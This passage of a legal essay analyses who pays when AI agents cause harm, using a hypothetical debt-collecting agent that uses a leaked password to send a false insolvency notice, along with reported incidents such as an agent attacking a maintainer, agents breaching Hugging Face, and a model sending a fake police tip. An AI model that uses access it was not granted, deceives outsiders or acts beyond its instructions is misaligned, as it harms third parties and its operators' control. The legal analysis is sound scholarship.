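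Courts judge defendants by what a reasonable person would have known and done at the time of the accident. If the debtor's case came to trial in 2029, experts would have to reconstruct how small firms supervised their agents in 2026. They would probably rely on the product's default settings, the developer's warnings and news reports of earlier incidents. An operator that had switched off a default approval step would have to explain why.

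Herbosch would hold users more accountable the better they can make an informed decision about using an agent. His example is a doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and relies on it anyway. On this approach, a security company would have to take more care than the invoice firm when using the same product, though neither could ignore a clear warning.

### Did the firm have to foresee a false insolvency notice?

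Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, even if it came about in an unusual way. A firm may therefore be liable even if it argues that nobody could have predicted what its agent did. In *Hughes v. Lord Advocate* (1963), a British case, workmen left paraffin lamps around an open manhole. A boy knocked one in, and the explosion burned him badly. He won because burns from a lamp were foreseeable, even though the explosion was not.

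Whether a harm was foreseeable depends on how broadly it is described. Every accident is foreseeable if the description is "something might go wrong," and none is if the description is as specific as "the agent will announce an insolvency on day four." For the invoice agent, a fair description is that software told to get money, with passwords in reach, might use them to put improper pressure on a debtor. After the reports about MJ Rathbun and Hugging Face, a firm could hardly call that risk far-fetched.

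Yao takes seriously the argument that this kind of failure is foreseeable even when the particular failure isn't. But that only helps to show that somebody had a duty to take care. It does not determine how to divide the blame between an operator and a developer when both could foresee the kind of failure but not the particular one.

The firm may also argue that the agent's own choice broke the chain of causation. Courts sometimes excuse a careless defendant because someone else later chose to do the harm, but not if the purpose of the defendant's duty was to guard against that choice. In *Home Office v. Dorset Yacht* (1970), officers in charge of young offenders on an island went to bed, and seven of the boys took a yacht and damaged another. The House of Lords held that the Home Office could be liable to the second yacht's owner, even though the boys had acted deliberately. The firm's argument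 looks weaker than the Home Office's, because operators use agents precisely so that the agents will choose the steps.

### What California's AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316, which Newsom signed in 2025, bans the crudest version of that argument. Since 1 January 2026, *Civil Code section 1714.46* has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

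Supporters of the bill pointed to a case involving Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a customer a discount that did not exist. The airline in effect told a Canadian tribunal that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", according to *AB 316* (2025), an analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The tribunal held the airline liable for negligent misrepresentation because it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate.

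The committee thought the bill would remove a defence that nobody seemed to have used in California and that would probably have failed anyway. TechNet, an industry group, feared that the bill would also remove arguments about foreseeability and so create strict liability. That fear had some basis, because the committee quoted another committee's view that the bill sought to stop defendants from arguing that an AI had acted unforeseeably.

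Senate amendments of 2 September then clarified which defences and evidence remained available, according to a later analysis, the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025). The final version, which GovBuddy's *AB 316* reproduces, lets defendants present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the comparative fault of others. The invoice firm therefore cannot argue that it is not liable because the agent did it, but it can argue that no reasonable firm would have foreseen the notice, that daily checks would not have stopped it, or that the developer was more to blame. A competent lawyer could present most of the forbidden argument as one about foreseeability.

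### Proving a lapse from the operator's own records

The debtor knows that its clients received a false notice, but not what instructions the firm gave the agent, which folders the agent could open, or whether anyone read the logs. It can demand these records through discovery, the stage of a US lawsuit when each side must hand over relevant documents, and it can seek the developer's records too. But it must first sue, then pay a lawyer and probably an expert, which could use up much of what it would recover on a $60,000 claim.

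The logs may also be missing. Yao would treat missing or selective logs as evidence of defective design, and would let courts draw conclusions against whoever controlled the logging or require that party to disprove fault. Currently, a federal judge can tell the jury to presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable only if the party that should have kept them meant to deprive its opponent of them. That rule doesn't apply to an operator that never switched on logging, because no records were lost. The debtor would do better to argue that running an agent without logs was itself careless. An operator's failure to check on its agent can count against it in negligence, even though it helps the operator under an intent-based standard.

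Even with full logs, the debtor must prove that the firm's lapse caused the loss. Suppose a court finds that the firm should have checked daily, and that a daily check had a 40% chance of saving the orders. Under the ordinary rule, the debtor gets nothing because the check would more likely than not have failed. Herbosch suggests borrowing "loss of chance" from medical malpractice law, where some courts award the total harm multiplied by the probability that the defendant's lapse caused it. The debtor would then receive 40% of $60,000, or $24,000.

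In September 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made such cases easier to prove while keeping fault as the basis of liability. A court could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems. Once a victim had proved fault, the court could in some circumstances have presumed that the fault caused the AI's output, unless the defendant rebutted this. An invoice-collecting agent would probably not have counted as high-risk, so the debtor would have gained little from the disclosure rule. The debtor could have relied on the presumption only if the court thought causation excessively difficult to prove.

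In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it did not foresee agreement among the EU's lawmakers. Axel Voss, who was steering the directive through the European Parliament, objected. Opponents thought the directive added little to the EU's AI Act and its newly revised product liability rules. The withdrawal became final later that year, and victims still depend on each country's rules of proof.

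### Negligent entrustment and negligent supervision

Two existing legal claims resemble the complaint that an operator gave its agent too much access and too little supervision. Negligent entrustment applies to people who hand something dangerous, typically a car, to somebody they know or should know is unfit to use it. Negligent supervision applies to an employer who knows or should know that an employee is likely to do a certain kind of harm and fails to prevent it. Both concern the defendant's own carelessness, so the debtor would not have to show that the firm is liable for everything its agent does.

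Neither claim fits exactly, because the victim can also sue a driver or an employee. But the debtor's bigger obstacle is showing that the firm had notice of the risk. The firm had had no earlier trouble with its agent, and knowing that agents sometimes misbehave may not be enough. As far as anyone knows, MJ Rathbun's operator had no warning before the agent attacked Shambaugh, but did have one afterwards. If the agent had attacked another maintainer three days later, while it was still running, that person would have had a much stronger claim than Shambaugh.

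### The debtor lost only money

Negligence law protects people's bodies and property much better than their income. Under the economic loss rule, a defendant generally has no duty to take care to avoid causing purely financial loss to someone with whom it has no special relationship. In *Robins Dry Dock v. Flint* (1927), a dry dock carelessly damaged a ship's propeller. The people who had chartered the ship lost the use of it during repairs, but they recovered nothing because they did not own it. Courts fear that without such a rule, one careless act could lead to claims from a vast number of people who lost business.

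Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, calls the result for AI a "remedial black hole". He imagines a stock trader whose escaped parrot says clever-sounding things about the market. Somebody who buys shares on the parrot's word and loses money has no claim against the trader. Ramakrishnan argues that existing doctrine would likewise give a stranger defrauded by an AI agent no claim against its developer. The rule may even prevent victims of break-ins from recovering their costs. He gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters a company's database without damaging it, so that the company has to spend heavily on investigation and protection. The rule could also bar Hugging Face from recovering some of its costs, though the company could reply that the agents had compromised its machines.

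The invoice debtor can avoid the rule because the notice was a false statement about its business. Defamation law compensates for lost business, and in most US states a private company need only prove that the speaker was negligent about whether the statement was true. *Dun & Bradstreet v. Greenmoss Builders* (1985) had similar facts. A teenage employee of a credit agency misread the records, and the agency told five subscribers that a building contractor had filed for bankruptcy. The contractor won $50,000 in compensation and $300,000 in punitive damages, and the Supreme Court let the award stand.

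The credit agency meant to send its report, whereas the invoice firm did not mean to send anything to the debtor's clients. The debtor would therefore have to argue that the firm negligently published the messages by letting the agent send them unchecked. That argument seems sound, but it helps only victims of false statements. If the agent had instead used the password to cancel the clients' orders, the debtor would have lost the same $60,000 but had a much weaker negligence claim.

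Courts have also made exceptions for supervision. In *Moore Charitable Foundation v. PJT Partners* (2023), New York's highest court allowed a negligent supervision claim against an investment bank whose employee had defrauded outsiders. The dissent objected that the loss was purely economic. The majority emphasised that the bank knew or should have known of the risk from the employee's past behaviour, so notice was again decisive.

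### Repairing negligence instead of replacing it

Ramakrishnan defends negligence, with some changes, as the main rule for companies that develop AI models, though most scholars who write about AI liability have wanted something stricter. A general duty of care covers cases that specialised rules miss, such as a developer's use of its own model before any sale, as happened in the Hugging Face breach. Negligence also lets courts consider the benefits that a model brings to people who never pay for it. Under strict liability, a developer that had to pay for all the harm without being able to charge for all the benefits might withhold useful abilities.

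Ramakrishnan proposes that courts make two changes. First, they would recognise a duty to take care not to release agents that do things that would be serious wrongs if a human did them, such as fraud, even when the victim loses only money. Second, they would adopt a "behavioral malfunction" doctrine, under which a jury could infer negligence from an agent's conduct alone if that conduct would be a crime or an intentional tort in a human, or clearly violates reasonable expectations of safety. The doctrine is modelled on *res ipsa loquitur* ("the thing speaks for itself"), which lets juries infer negligence from accidents that do not ordinarily happen without it.

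All of this applies to OpenAI, which built the agents it was running, but less of it applies to a firm that rents an agent. Ramakrishnan bases the wider duty partly on the safety commitments that developers have made to governments, and partly on their having created the agent and its tendencies. The invoice firm made no such commitments and did not create its agent, but it did choose the agent's task and access. The bank in *Moore* had not created its employee either.

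The malfunction doctrine is harder to apply to the firm, because a false insolvency notice suggests that someone was careless, but it could as easily have been the developer. The argument from wider benefits is also weaker for an operator that uses an agent to collect its own debts. However, Ramakrishnan suggests that many participants other than developers might be liable only for gross negligence or recklessness. A court that put the invoice firm in that group would probably not hold it liable.

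His answer to the complaint that AI is too opaque for negligence law works for any operator. Judges look at training and accident rates to decide whether an employer supervised its staff properly, without understanding how the employees' brains work. They can likewise examine an operator's instructions, permissions and checks without knowing why the model took a particular step.

### Sorting cases by who did the planning

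Yao starts with how the human and the agent shared the planning. The idea of shared planning comes from the philosopher Michael Bratman, who holds that people act together when their plans interlock and each adjusts to the other. Yao claims only that working with an agent resembles this closely enough to show where the planning broke down, not that software has intentions of this kind.

A person may use AI as a pure tool, controlling each step, in which case ordinary product rules apply. In collaborative planning, the human sets the goal and the agent chooses the means, or the agent gives advice and the human acts on it. In "autonomous drift", the agent replaces the human's goal with another. Yao would apply these labels to the particular harmful step, and would have courts check the logs for four things:

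- **A goal set by a human.** The invoice firm told the agent to collect its debts.
- **A chain of steps from that goal to the harm.** The agent apparently entered the portal and sent the notice to get the debtor to pay.
- **Permission for the step.** The firm had given the agent no right to use the debtor's portal.
- **A high-risk boundary crossed without confirmation.** The notice affected outsiders and had legal consequences, and nobody approved it.

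When an agent pursues a human's goal by unauthorised means, the case counts as collaborative planning. Yao compares the operator to someone who hires an independent contractor and specifies the result but not the method. Such a person is generally not liable for the contractor's methods, so responsibility would tend to shift to whoever built or deployed the agent without adequate limits. In a case of drift, the user would not be liable at all, and the developer would be strictly liable.

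This seems right for Sebastian Heyneman, whose story Yao takes from the *New York Times*. He asked an agent to get him a speaking slot or some meetings at Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing about $31,000, and he ended up paying nearly €4,000 to attend. He suffered the loss himself, and he had never approved the sponsorship.

The comparison with hiring a contractor works less well when the loss falls on a stranger, who could sue a careless contractor but cannot sue an agent. An operator could also improve its legal position by giving vaguer instructions about how to do the job, because it would then look more like someone who hired a contractor. Yao limits this by reducing protection for users who knowingly grant broad autonomy or ignore warning signs. The operator's liability for the attack on Shambaugh, for example, would depend on both factors. The invoice firm is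 also hard to classify, because it is a user that set a goal and, in Yao's terms, arguably a deployer that decided what the agent could access.

Yao's standard of care for developers is easier to adapt. A reasonable agent would ask for confirmation before high-risk acts, show how certain it is, periodically check that it is still pursuing the user's goal, and keep logs that nobody can alter undetected. A court could ask whether the invoice firm's product offered these features and whether the firm had used them. Yao admits that people may get used to confirmation requests and approve them without reading, so clicking "yes" would be weak evidence of care.

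### Harm that remains after reasonable care

Hawthorne, in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, questions whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties. Under the Hand formula, some preventable harm will always remain. If fifty firms like the invoice firm each have a 2% chance a year of causing a $60,000 loss that daily checks would prevent, then on average one outsider a year loses $60,000. None of the firms has to make the checks, and skipping them saves the firms $100,000 a year in total. That is more than the outsider loses, but the firms keep the savings and the outsider has no claim.

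Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, objects that current science cannot predict or prevent some harmful behaviour, so a court cannot name a precaution that the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model may itself be careless. He quotes Lord Reid's remark in *Bolton v. Stone* (1951) that if people cannot play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, they should not play there at all. An operator can likewise be negligent for giving an agent a job that no amount of supervision would make reasonably safe.

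The reply covers only risks large enough to make the whole activity unreasonable. Bessie Stone, the claimant in that case, was standing in the road outside her house when a cricket ball hit her. Players had hit balls out of the ground only about six times in thirty years, and the House of Lords held that the club had not been negligent. The invoice debtor would be in her position if the agent had found a way into the portal even though the firm had locked away its old emails and checked the logs every day.

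## Is an agent like a dangerous animal?

Long before software existed, judges had to decide who should pay for harm done by something that acts on its own. An animal can hurt a stranger against its keeper's wishes and cannot pay compensation. Courts and legislatures have sometimes made the keeper pay even if the keeper was careful. These rules cover only animals, so the invoice debtor could not rely on them directly, but a legislature could write similar rules for agents.

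### A monkey, an elephant and the first bite

In *May v. Burdett* (1846), a monkey bit Sophia May. She claimed that its keeper knew it was apt to bite, but she did not accuse him of guarding it carelessly. The keeper argued that she had no case unless he had been careless. The court disagreed and held that keeping the monkey after learning it was apt to bite was enough to make him liable.

If the animal belongs to a wild species, the victim doesn't have to prove that the keeper knew it was dangerous. In *Behrens v. Bertram Mills Circus* (1957), a line of circus elephants was walking past a funfair booth when a small dog ran out and barked at one of them. The elephant went after the dog and knocked down the booth, injuring Mrs Behrens, who was inside. Mr Justice Devlin found that this elephant was highly trained and no more dangerous than a cow. The circus still had to pay, because the law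 classed all elephants as dangerous, however tame. It was no defence that someone else's dog had provoked the elephant.

For agents, the equivalent of the barking dog is prompt injection, in which outsiders hide instructions in a web page or an email in the hope that an agent will follow them. Under a rule like the one in *Behrens*, an operator whose agent harmed a bystander after reading such instructions would have to pay, though it could try to recover the money from whoever wrote them.

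The wild-animal rule in section 22 of the *Restatement (Third)* applies to categories of animal that people have not generally domesticated and that are likely to injure someone unless restrained. Domestic animals such as dogs and horses fall under the scienter rule in section 23. Their keeper is strictly liable if the keeper knows, or has reason to know, that the animal has dangerous tendencies abnormal for its category, and the harm results from those tendencies. If a dog has bitten someone, its owner is strictly liable for the next bite, but not for injuries to a cyclist whom the dog knocks over while chasing a ball. An owner whose dog lunges at every visitor has enough warning to be strictly liable even for a first bite, so the common saying that this rule gives every dog one free bite is slightly wrong.

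Victims can usually sue a careless keeper for negligence as well. New York was an exception for nearly two decades, because its highest court let victims of domestic animals sue only under the scienter rule. A careless owner who had no warning that the animal was dangerous paid nothing. The court abandoned that position in *Flanders v. Goodfellow* (2025), a case about a dog that attacked a postal worker. Other states had gone further in favour of victims by passing dog-bite statutes. California's statute makes owners liable for bites in public places, or wherever the victim had a right to be, even if the dog had never bitten anyone before. It covers only bites, so the cyclist would still have to prove negligence.

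Section 21 sets a separate rule for livestock. If they stray onto someone else's land, their owner is strictly liable for the physical harm they do there, even if they had never strayed before. Much of the American West once had the opposite rule. Cattle could roam, and a farmer who wanted to keep them out had to build a fence.

### Horses that bolt and dogs that work

Section 2 of the UK's Animals Act 1971 also separates dangerous species from the rest, but it is stricter on keepers of ordinary animals than the American rule. The keeper of an ordinary animal is strictly liable if three conditions hold. First, the damage must be of a kind that the animal was likely to cause unless restrained, or that was likely to be severe if the animal caused it. Second, the danger must come from characteristics that are not normal for the species, or that are normal only "at particular times or in particular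 circumstances". Third, the keeper must have known of those characteristics.

The House of Lords decided *Mirvahedy v. Henley* (2003) on the words about particular circumstances. Something frightened the Henleys' horses one night, and they broke out of their field and ran onto a main road, where one collided with Mr Mirvahedy's car and badly injured him. The trial judge found that the Henleys had not been negligent about their fencing, but the Lords held them liable by three votes to two. The majority thought it was enough that horses normally bolt when frightened, even if they do not normally bolt at other times. In *Welsh v. Stokes* (2007), the Court of Appeal added that a keeper need only know how horses in general behave in such circumstances.

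This matters for agents because many of them behave well until something blocks them. An agent that sends a debtor polite reminders for three days, then tries a password when the debtor ignores them, resembles a horse that bolts. Under section 23 of the Restatement, the operator could reply that all agents of this type do the same, so the tendency is not abnormal for the category. The victim's case would then get weaker as the fault became more common, a result the British rule avoids.

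Under section 833 of the German Civil Code, anyone who keeps an animal is strictly liable if it kills or injures a person or damages property. Since 1908, there has been an exception for domestic animals that serve the keeper's trade or livelihood. The keeper of such an animal is not liable if they prove that they supervised it with proper care, or that such care would not have prevented the damage. This defence covers a farm dog but not a family pet. An equivalent rule for agents would be harsher on a hobbyist like MJ Rathbun's operator than on a business.

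Rachum-Twaig, in *Whose Robot Is It Anyway?* (2020), proposes something similar for robots, a term that here includes software. He thinks plain strict liability could be an excessive burden, because people want such systems to act in ways that nobody can fully predict. He would instead presume negligence unless the defendant had met requirements fixed in advance, such as monitoring the system, building in an emergency brake and supplying updates. If the defendant had met them, the ordinary rules would apply and the victim would have to prove negligence. This would give operators more certainty than section 833, under which a keeper learns only in court whether its supervision was good enough.

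Most of these rules compensate people only for injury or property damage, so a legislature would have to extend them to financial loss before the invoice debtor could recover its $60,000. If it did, the results would be as follows.

| Rule | When the keeper pays | The invoice firm under an equivalent rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Whenever the animal does harm | Pays, if the law classes such agents as dangerous |
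| Scienter rule (Restatement, section 23) | It knew or had reason to know of an abnormal dangerous tendency | Probably does not pay, because the agent had given no trouble before day four |
| Animals Act, section 2(2) | It knew the animal could be dangerous, if only in some circumstances | Pays if it knew that such agents may misuse passwords when debtors ignore them |
| Straying livestock | The animal strayed onto someone's land and did damage | Pays, if entering a portal counts as straying |
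| Dog-bite statute | The dog bit someone who had a right to be there | Pays, if the statute names this sort of act |
| Working animals (German Civil Code, section 833) | It cannot prove proper supervision, or that supervision would have made no difference | Probably pays, because it left a password within the agent's reach |

The German rule would also help the debtor with causation. If a daily check had a 40% chance of saving the orders, the debtor would lose under the ordinary American rule. Under the German rule, the firm must prove that the check would have failed. A 60% chance of failure would probably not be enough, because German judges generally have to be convinced of a fact rather than find it slightly more likely than not.

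### Is the danger in the species or the individual?

The law could treat agents like elephants and make operators strictly liable for every agent above some level of capability, or it could treat them like dogs and impose strict liability only after a particular agent has misbehaved. The first approach spares courts from studying each agent, but somebody has to list which kinds of agent are dangerous.

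In the Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, suggests rating agents by how dangerous they are and how "domesticated" they are, meaning how firmly somebody controls and answers for them. Air Canada's chatbot is a Pomeranian because it did little harm and had a clear owner. A military system is a pit bull because it also has a clear owner but can do far more harm. An agent with no clear owner is a fox if it does little harm, and a wolf if it can empty someone's crypto wallet.

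Weinstock's example of a fox sounds like MJ Rathbun, but that agent had an owner, though an anonymous one, so it was closer to a badly supervised dog. His wolf also differs from the wild animal of tort law. A wolf in a forest has no keeper for a victim to sue, while someone who keeps a wolf in the garden is strictly liable for its bites. Weinstock also worries about agents that people start and then forget, which he compares to stray dogs. The Animals Act deals with strays by holding the last keeper responsible until somebody else takes the animal over.

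On Weinstock's scale of danger, access to money makes an agent much more dangerous, so a list of dangerous models would not be enough. An elephant is dangerous wherever it is kept, but the same model may be harmless when it looks up recipes and dangerous when it has a company's bank login. The operator chooses the access, so it partly decides whether its agent belongs to a dangerous class. A workable class rule would have to cover the combination of an agent and its access, such as "any agent that can write to outsiders in a company's name".

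Another problem with judging agents one at a time is that it is unclear what counts as the same agent. One terrier's bite is very weak evidence about other terriers. But if a thousand firms run agents on the same model, the agents are nearly copies of one animal, differing mainly in their instructions, tools and stored notes. In October 2026 the developer Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a fake tip to police during testing, as Stanciuc reported. A firm that runs the same model has better reason to worry about false reports than a dog owner who hears about a bite in the next town. How much better depends on whether its agent has similar tools and a similar task, and on whether the developer has changed the model since.

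A developer's safety report could give an operator the knowledge that the scienter rule requires. Suppose the report on the invoice firm's product stated that in 3 of 1,000 test runs the agent found a password and used it without permission. If the firm had read this, it would know of the tendency. If it had never opened the report, it probably would not be liable, because American lawyers distinguish "reason to know" from "should know". Somebody has reason to know a fact if the information they already have points to it, and they need not look for more. The Animals Act requires actual knowledge by the keeper or an employee in charge of the animal.

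Under the scienter rule, operators would therefore benefit from not reading warnings, much as they benefit from not opening the logs under an intent-based standard. A legislature could reduce this problem by treating every operator as having read any warning the developer displayed at setup. Even then, the warning would have to match the harm. A warning that the agent "may behave unexpectedly" would be too general, because it describes nearly all software. A warning about passwords fits the invoice case better, but the firm could argue that the debtor lost its orders because of a lie and that the warning did not mention lying.

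Once an operator has seen its own agent do harm, these difficulties mostly disappear. If MJ Rathbun had attacked a second maintainer, a scienter rule would have made its operator liable regardless of how well the operator was supervising it by then.

### Reservoirs and railcars

Strict liability also applies to some dangerous activities that don't involve animals. In *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), a Lancashire mill owner hired contractors to build a reservoir. They found old mine shafts under the site and failed to seal them properly. When the reservoir filled, the water burst through and flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had not been careless himself, but he had to pay. Mr Justice Blackburn, whose reasoning the House of Lords approved, compared him to the owner of straying cattle. He said that someone who brings onto his land a thing likely to do mischief if it escapes keeps it there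 at his own risk. Lord Cairns limited the rule to "non-natural" uses of land.

In *Rylands*, the person who used the reservoir had to pay for the damage, even though it was the builders who had been careless. An operator could be in the same position if its agent caused harm because of a developer's mistake.

American courts turned *Rylands* into a rule about abnormally dangerous activities, such as blasting. Under section 20 of the *Restatement (Third)*, an activity qualifies if it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and if it is not in common usage. The Institute for Law & AI's *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) likewise limits the doctrine to "unusual activities".

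In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) argues that advanced AI belongs on the list. Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke, compares it to dynamite, which may throw debris somewhere unexpected however careful the blaster is. Developers themselves say that models are getting better at breaking into systems and that guardrails will never be perfect. OpenAI took nearly a week to realise that it was responsible for the Hugging Face breach. Under strict liability, a jury would not need to decide what reasonable care means in a field that changes every few months. Porcaro suggests that the hosting provider and the user might be jointly and severally liable, meaning the victim could collect the full amount from either. The invoice firm could then owe all $60,000, even if the host was better placed to prevent the harm.

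Agents have trouble with each of the Restatement's conditions.

Strict liability for dangerous activities is meant for risk that remains despite reasonable care. In *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a railcar leaked a toxic, flammable chemical in the railway's yard near Chicago. The railway had to pay $981,000 for the clean-up and sued the manufacturer that shipped the chemical. Judge Richard Posner refused to apply strict liability. He reasoned that the car leaked because somebody had failed to maintain or inspect it, not because the chemical had eaten through it, and that negligence law could deal with that failure. The invoice case looks similar, since an hour's work would have kept the old emails away from the agent. The Hugging Face breach is a better candidate for strict liability, because the test was meant to find out what the models could break. But if the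 researchers who blamed human error in the test environment were right, Posner's reasoning would apply to OpenAI too.

Whether a risk is **highly significant** depends on both how likely the harm is and how bad it would be. If one task in 100,000 causes a $60,000 loss, the expected harm is 60 cents a task. Blasting next to houses is far riskier, and running hundreds of agents that are trying to hack something might be too.

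Porcaro concedes that courts have traditionally looked for injuries and property damage, not financial loss and stolen data. He thinks courts could extend the doctrine to these harms, especially where a break-in has physical effects. The doctrine would already cover an agent that shuts down a hospital's power, but covering a false insolvency notice would require extending it.

**The activity must not be in common usage.** Driving kills many people, but it is too common to qualify. The Restatement's commentary treats electricity transmission the same way because the wires are everywhere, even though only a few companies transmit it. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Wall Street firms, retailers and airlines are using agents in more of their operations. A court could hardly call that uncommon, but it could find that testing a model's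 hacking ability with the usual filters off is uncommon, since very few organisations do it.

Posner's opinion supports drawing the line there. He wrote that abnormal danger is a property of activities, not of substances. Applied to AI, this means a court should ask whether the operator's particular use of its agent was abnormally dangerous, not whether agents are dangerous in general. Using an agent to collect invoices is probably not abnormally dangerous.

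### Who would pay under the proposals for reform?

Several people and institutions want legislatures or courts to go beyond current doctrine. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It?* argues that the law should treat developing frontier AI "like housing wild animals or blasting dynamite". Like most American proposals, it focuses on developers.

For several years, Gabriel Weil, the Houston law professor, has made the academic case for strict liability. His *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (30 October 2026) calls for three changes to hold AI companies responsible for the conduct of their systems and for catastrophic risks. His earlier essay, *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024), argues for strict liability because AI companies create risks that other people bear, and making the companies pay is the standard economic remedy. It also argues that negligence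 law requires only well-established precautions, so it gives companies no reason to look for new ones.

In that essay Weil would also let courts award punitive damages for near misses, because no company could pay for an actual catastrophe. In his example, an AI system deceives and coerces a hundred people into joining a drug trial, and each suffers $100,000 of harm. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred participants would receive another $20 million. "AI developers and deployers" would pay, so an operator could owe these damages too.

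Weil admits that most AI cases would not meet the existing test for punitive damages, and that courts dislike awards that are a high multiple of the compensation. The multiple in his example is 200, while the US Supreme Court has said that few awards above a single-digit multiple will satisfy due process. A jury would also find it difficult to arrive at the 0.2% figure. He replies that regulators have to guess at the same risks before anything has gone wrong.

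The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, has drafted a bill for state legislatures called the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill declares developing, training and releasing frontier models to be an abnormally dangerous activity. Developers would be strictly liable, but only for harm on the scale of 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, a significant disruption of critical infrastructure or more than $1 billion in property damage. The bill exempts unaffiliated operators and voids contracts that would make them reimburse the developer. Those operators would remain liable under other law, including negligence.

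Like a rule for a dangerous species, this rule covers a whole class, defined partly by the computing power used in training (more than 10²⁶ operations, in the draft). But its main limit is the harm that results. The institute's own summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), says that frontier development is ultra-hazardous "only when a frontier AI model causes catastrophic harm". Under the common law, whether an activity is ultra-hazardous depends on its risk beforehand, so someone who uses explosives pays for even one broken window. Under the bill, a developer whose model did $900 million of property damage and no other listed harm would face only the ordinary rules. The invoice debtor would get nothing from the bill. Losses of $60,000 would pass the threshold only if there were more than 16,600 of them within a year, and lost orders may not count as property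 damage anyway.

U.S. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act on 7 October 2026, according to the press release carried by Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that the bill would make it easier for third parties to sue developers, and Stanciuc adds that developers would be responsible even if they had taken reasonable care. The invoice debtor is such a third party and, if the final bill covers purely financial loss, could sue the developer without proving that anyone was careless. The bill does not target the firm that launched the agent and left the password in reach.

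The Trump administration also prefers to place responsibility on developers, though under existing law. Eastland reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, support holding them financially responsible. She also quotes a researcher, Ben Hayum, who says it is still unsettled whether users share responsibility for what they instruct models to do.

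In a resolution of October 2020, the European Parliament instead asked the European Commission to make the operators of high-risk AI systems strictly liable. "Operator" covered both the front-end operator, who controls the system's use and benefits from it, and the back-end operator, who continuously defines its features and provides essential support. A firm that rents an agent would be the front-end operator, the developer hosting it would often be the back-end operator, and a victim could claim the full amount from either. The proposed caps on compensation were €2 million for death or injury and €1 million for damage to property or for significant immaterial harm that led to a verifiable economic loss. Front-end operators would have had to carry insurance.

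An invoice-collecting agent would probably not have been on the high-risk list. For systems not on the list, the Parliament proposed a rule much like the German one for working animals. The law would presume that the operator was at fault unless it could show, for example, that it had chosen a suitable system, set it up properly, monitored it and installed updates. The invoice firm would have had trouble showing that it had set its agent up properly. The Commission did not adopt the plan. The directive it proposed in 2022, and later withdrew, kept fault as the basis of liability.

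*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online essay written after the Hugging Face breach, proposes that whoever deploys a model be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves. The essay's examples suggest that the deployer is usually the company that provides the model, not the operator who uses it. Anthropic would be liable for Claude even when it runs on Google's hardware, and private individuals would be liable only for models they run themselves, which the essay predicts would apply to a tiny percentage of users. The invoice firm rents its agent, so it would probably not be liable.

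The essay would also apply the rule to crimes, but the animal analogy counts against doing so. One commenter accepted that they should pay the medical bills if their dog bit someone, but thought it "frankly deranged" for the law to treat them as if they had intentionally bitten the victim. The commenter is right about existing law, because strict liability for animals is a rule about compensation.

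### Cows are common too

Critics of strict liability say that agents are too common and too useful to fall under rules made for tigers and dynamite. That is a good argument against calling every agent abnormally dangerous, but it is less persuasive against strict liability in general, because cattle are also common and useful, and their owners still pay for the damage when the animals stray. Weil answers the argument from usefulness by saying that governments can subsidise valuable AI directly, without letting its makers leave the damage to other people. An older Restatement let courts weigh an activity's value to the community before imposing strict liability, but the current test omits that factor.

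Pearson (2026) accepts that AI models are unpredictable but draws nearly the opposite conclusion from Porcaro's. Because the technology is so complex and changes so fast, Pearson argues for a "negligence shield" for end users, to promote useful development under clear rules. A five-person firm knows less about its agent than a farmer knows about cows. But the debtor knows even less and had no say in whether the firm used an agent.

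Risks also vary from task to task, and a single rule would treat an agent that sorts holiday photos like one that holds a company's passwords. The livestock rule and the dog-bite statutes make owners strictly liable for only some of what their animals do. A legislature could similarly make operators strictly liable for a few named acts, such as entering an account without permission or sending false statements to outsiders. The photo agent's operator would then face little risk of strict liability, and nobody would need to decide whether agents as a whole are more like wild or domestic animals.

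The analogy is weakest on instructions. A circus can train an elephant, but it cannot tell one to collect debts politely and expect it to work out the rest. In the comments on the no-fault essay, one person objected that AI is a machine, and another replied that a tractor told to plant seeds does not break into the neighbour's shed to steal some. An operator's instructions can make an agent safer or more dangerous, yet under a strict animal rule the firm that wrote "politely and lawfully" would pay as much as one that wrote "get the money, whatever it takes". Another comment in the same discussion called AI "far more similar to an employee than a dog". When an employee harms a stranger, courts consider what job the employer had given them.

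## Is an agent like an employee?

Under vicarious liability, an employer must pay for a tort that an employee commits in the course of the job, even if the employer did nothing wrong. Suppose a courier runs a red light and hits a cyclist. The cyclist must prove that the courier drove carelessly, worked for the company and was on the job. The company must pay even if it checked his licence and trained him well. The courier is liable too, but victims usually sue the company because it has more money.

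If the same rule applied to AI agents, good supervision would be no defence for the operator. But the victim would still have to show that the agent behaved wrongfully, which the victim of a straying cow doesn't have to do. If the invoice agent had sent only polite, accurate reminders, and the debtor's bank had called in a loan after seeing one, the firm would owe nothing, because a human clerk would have committed no tort by sending them.

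### The omnibus company's printed cards

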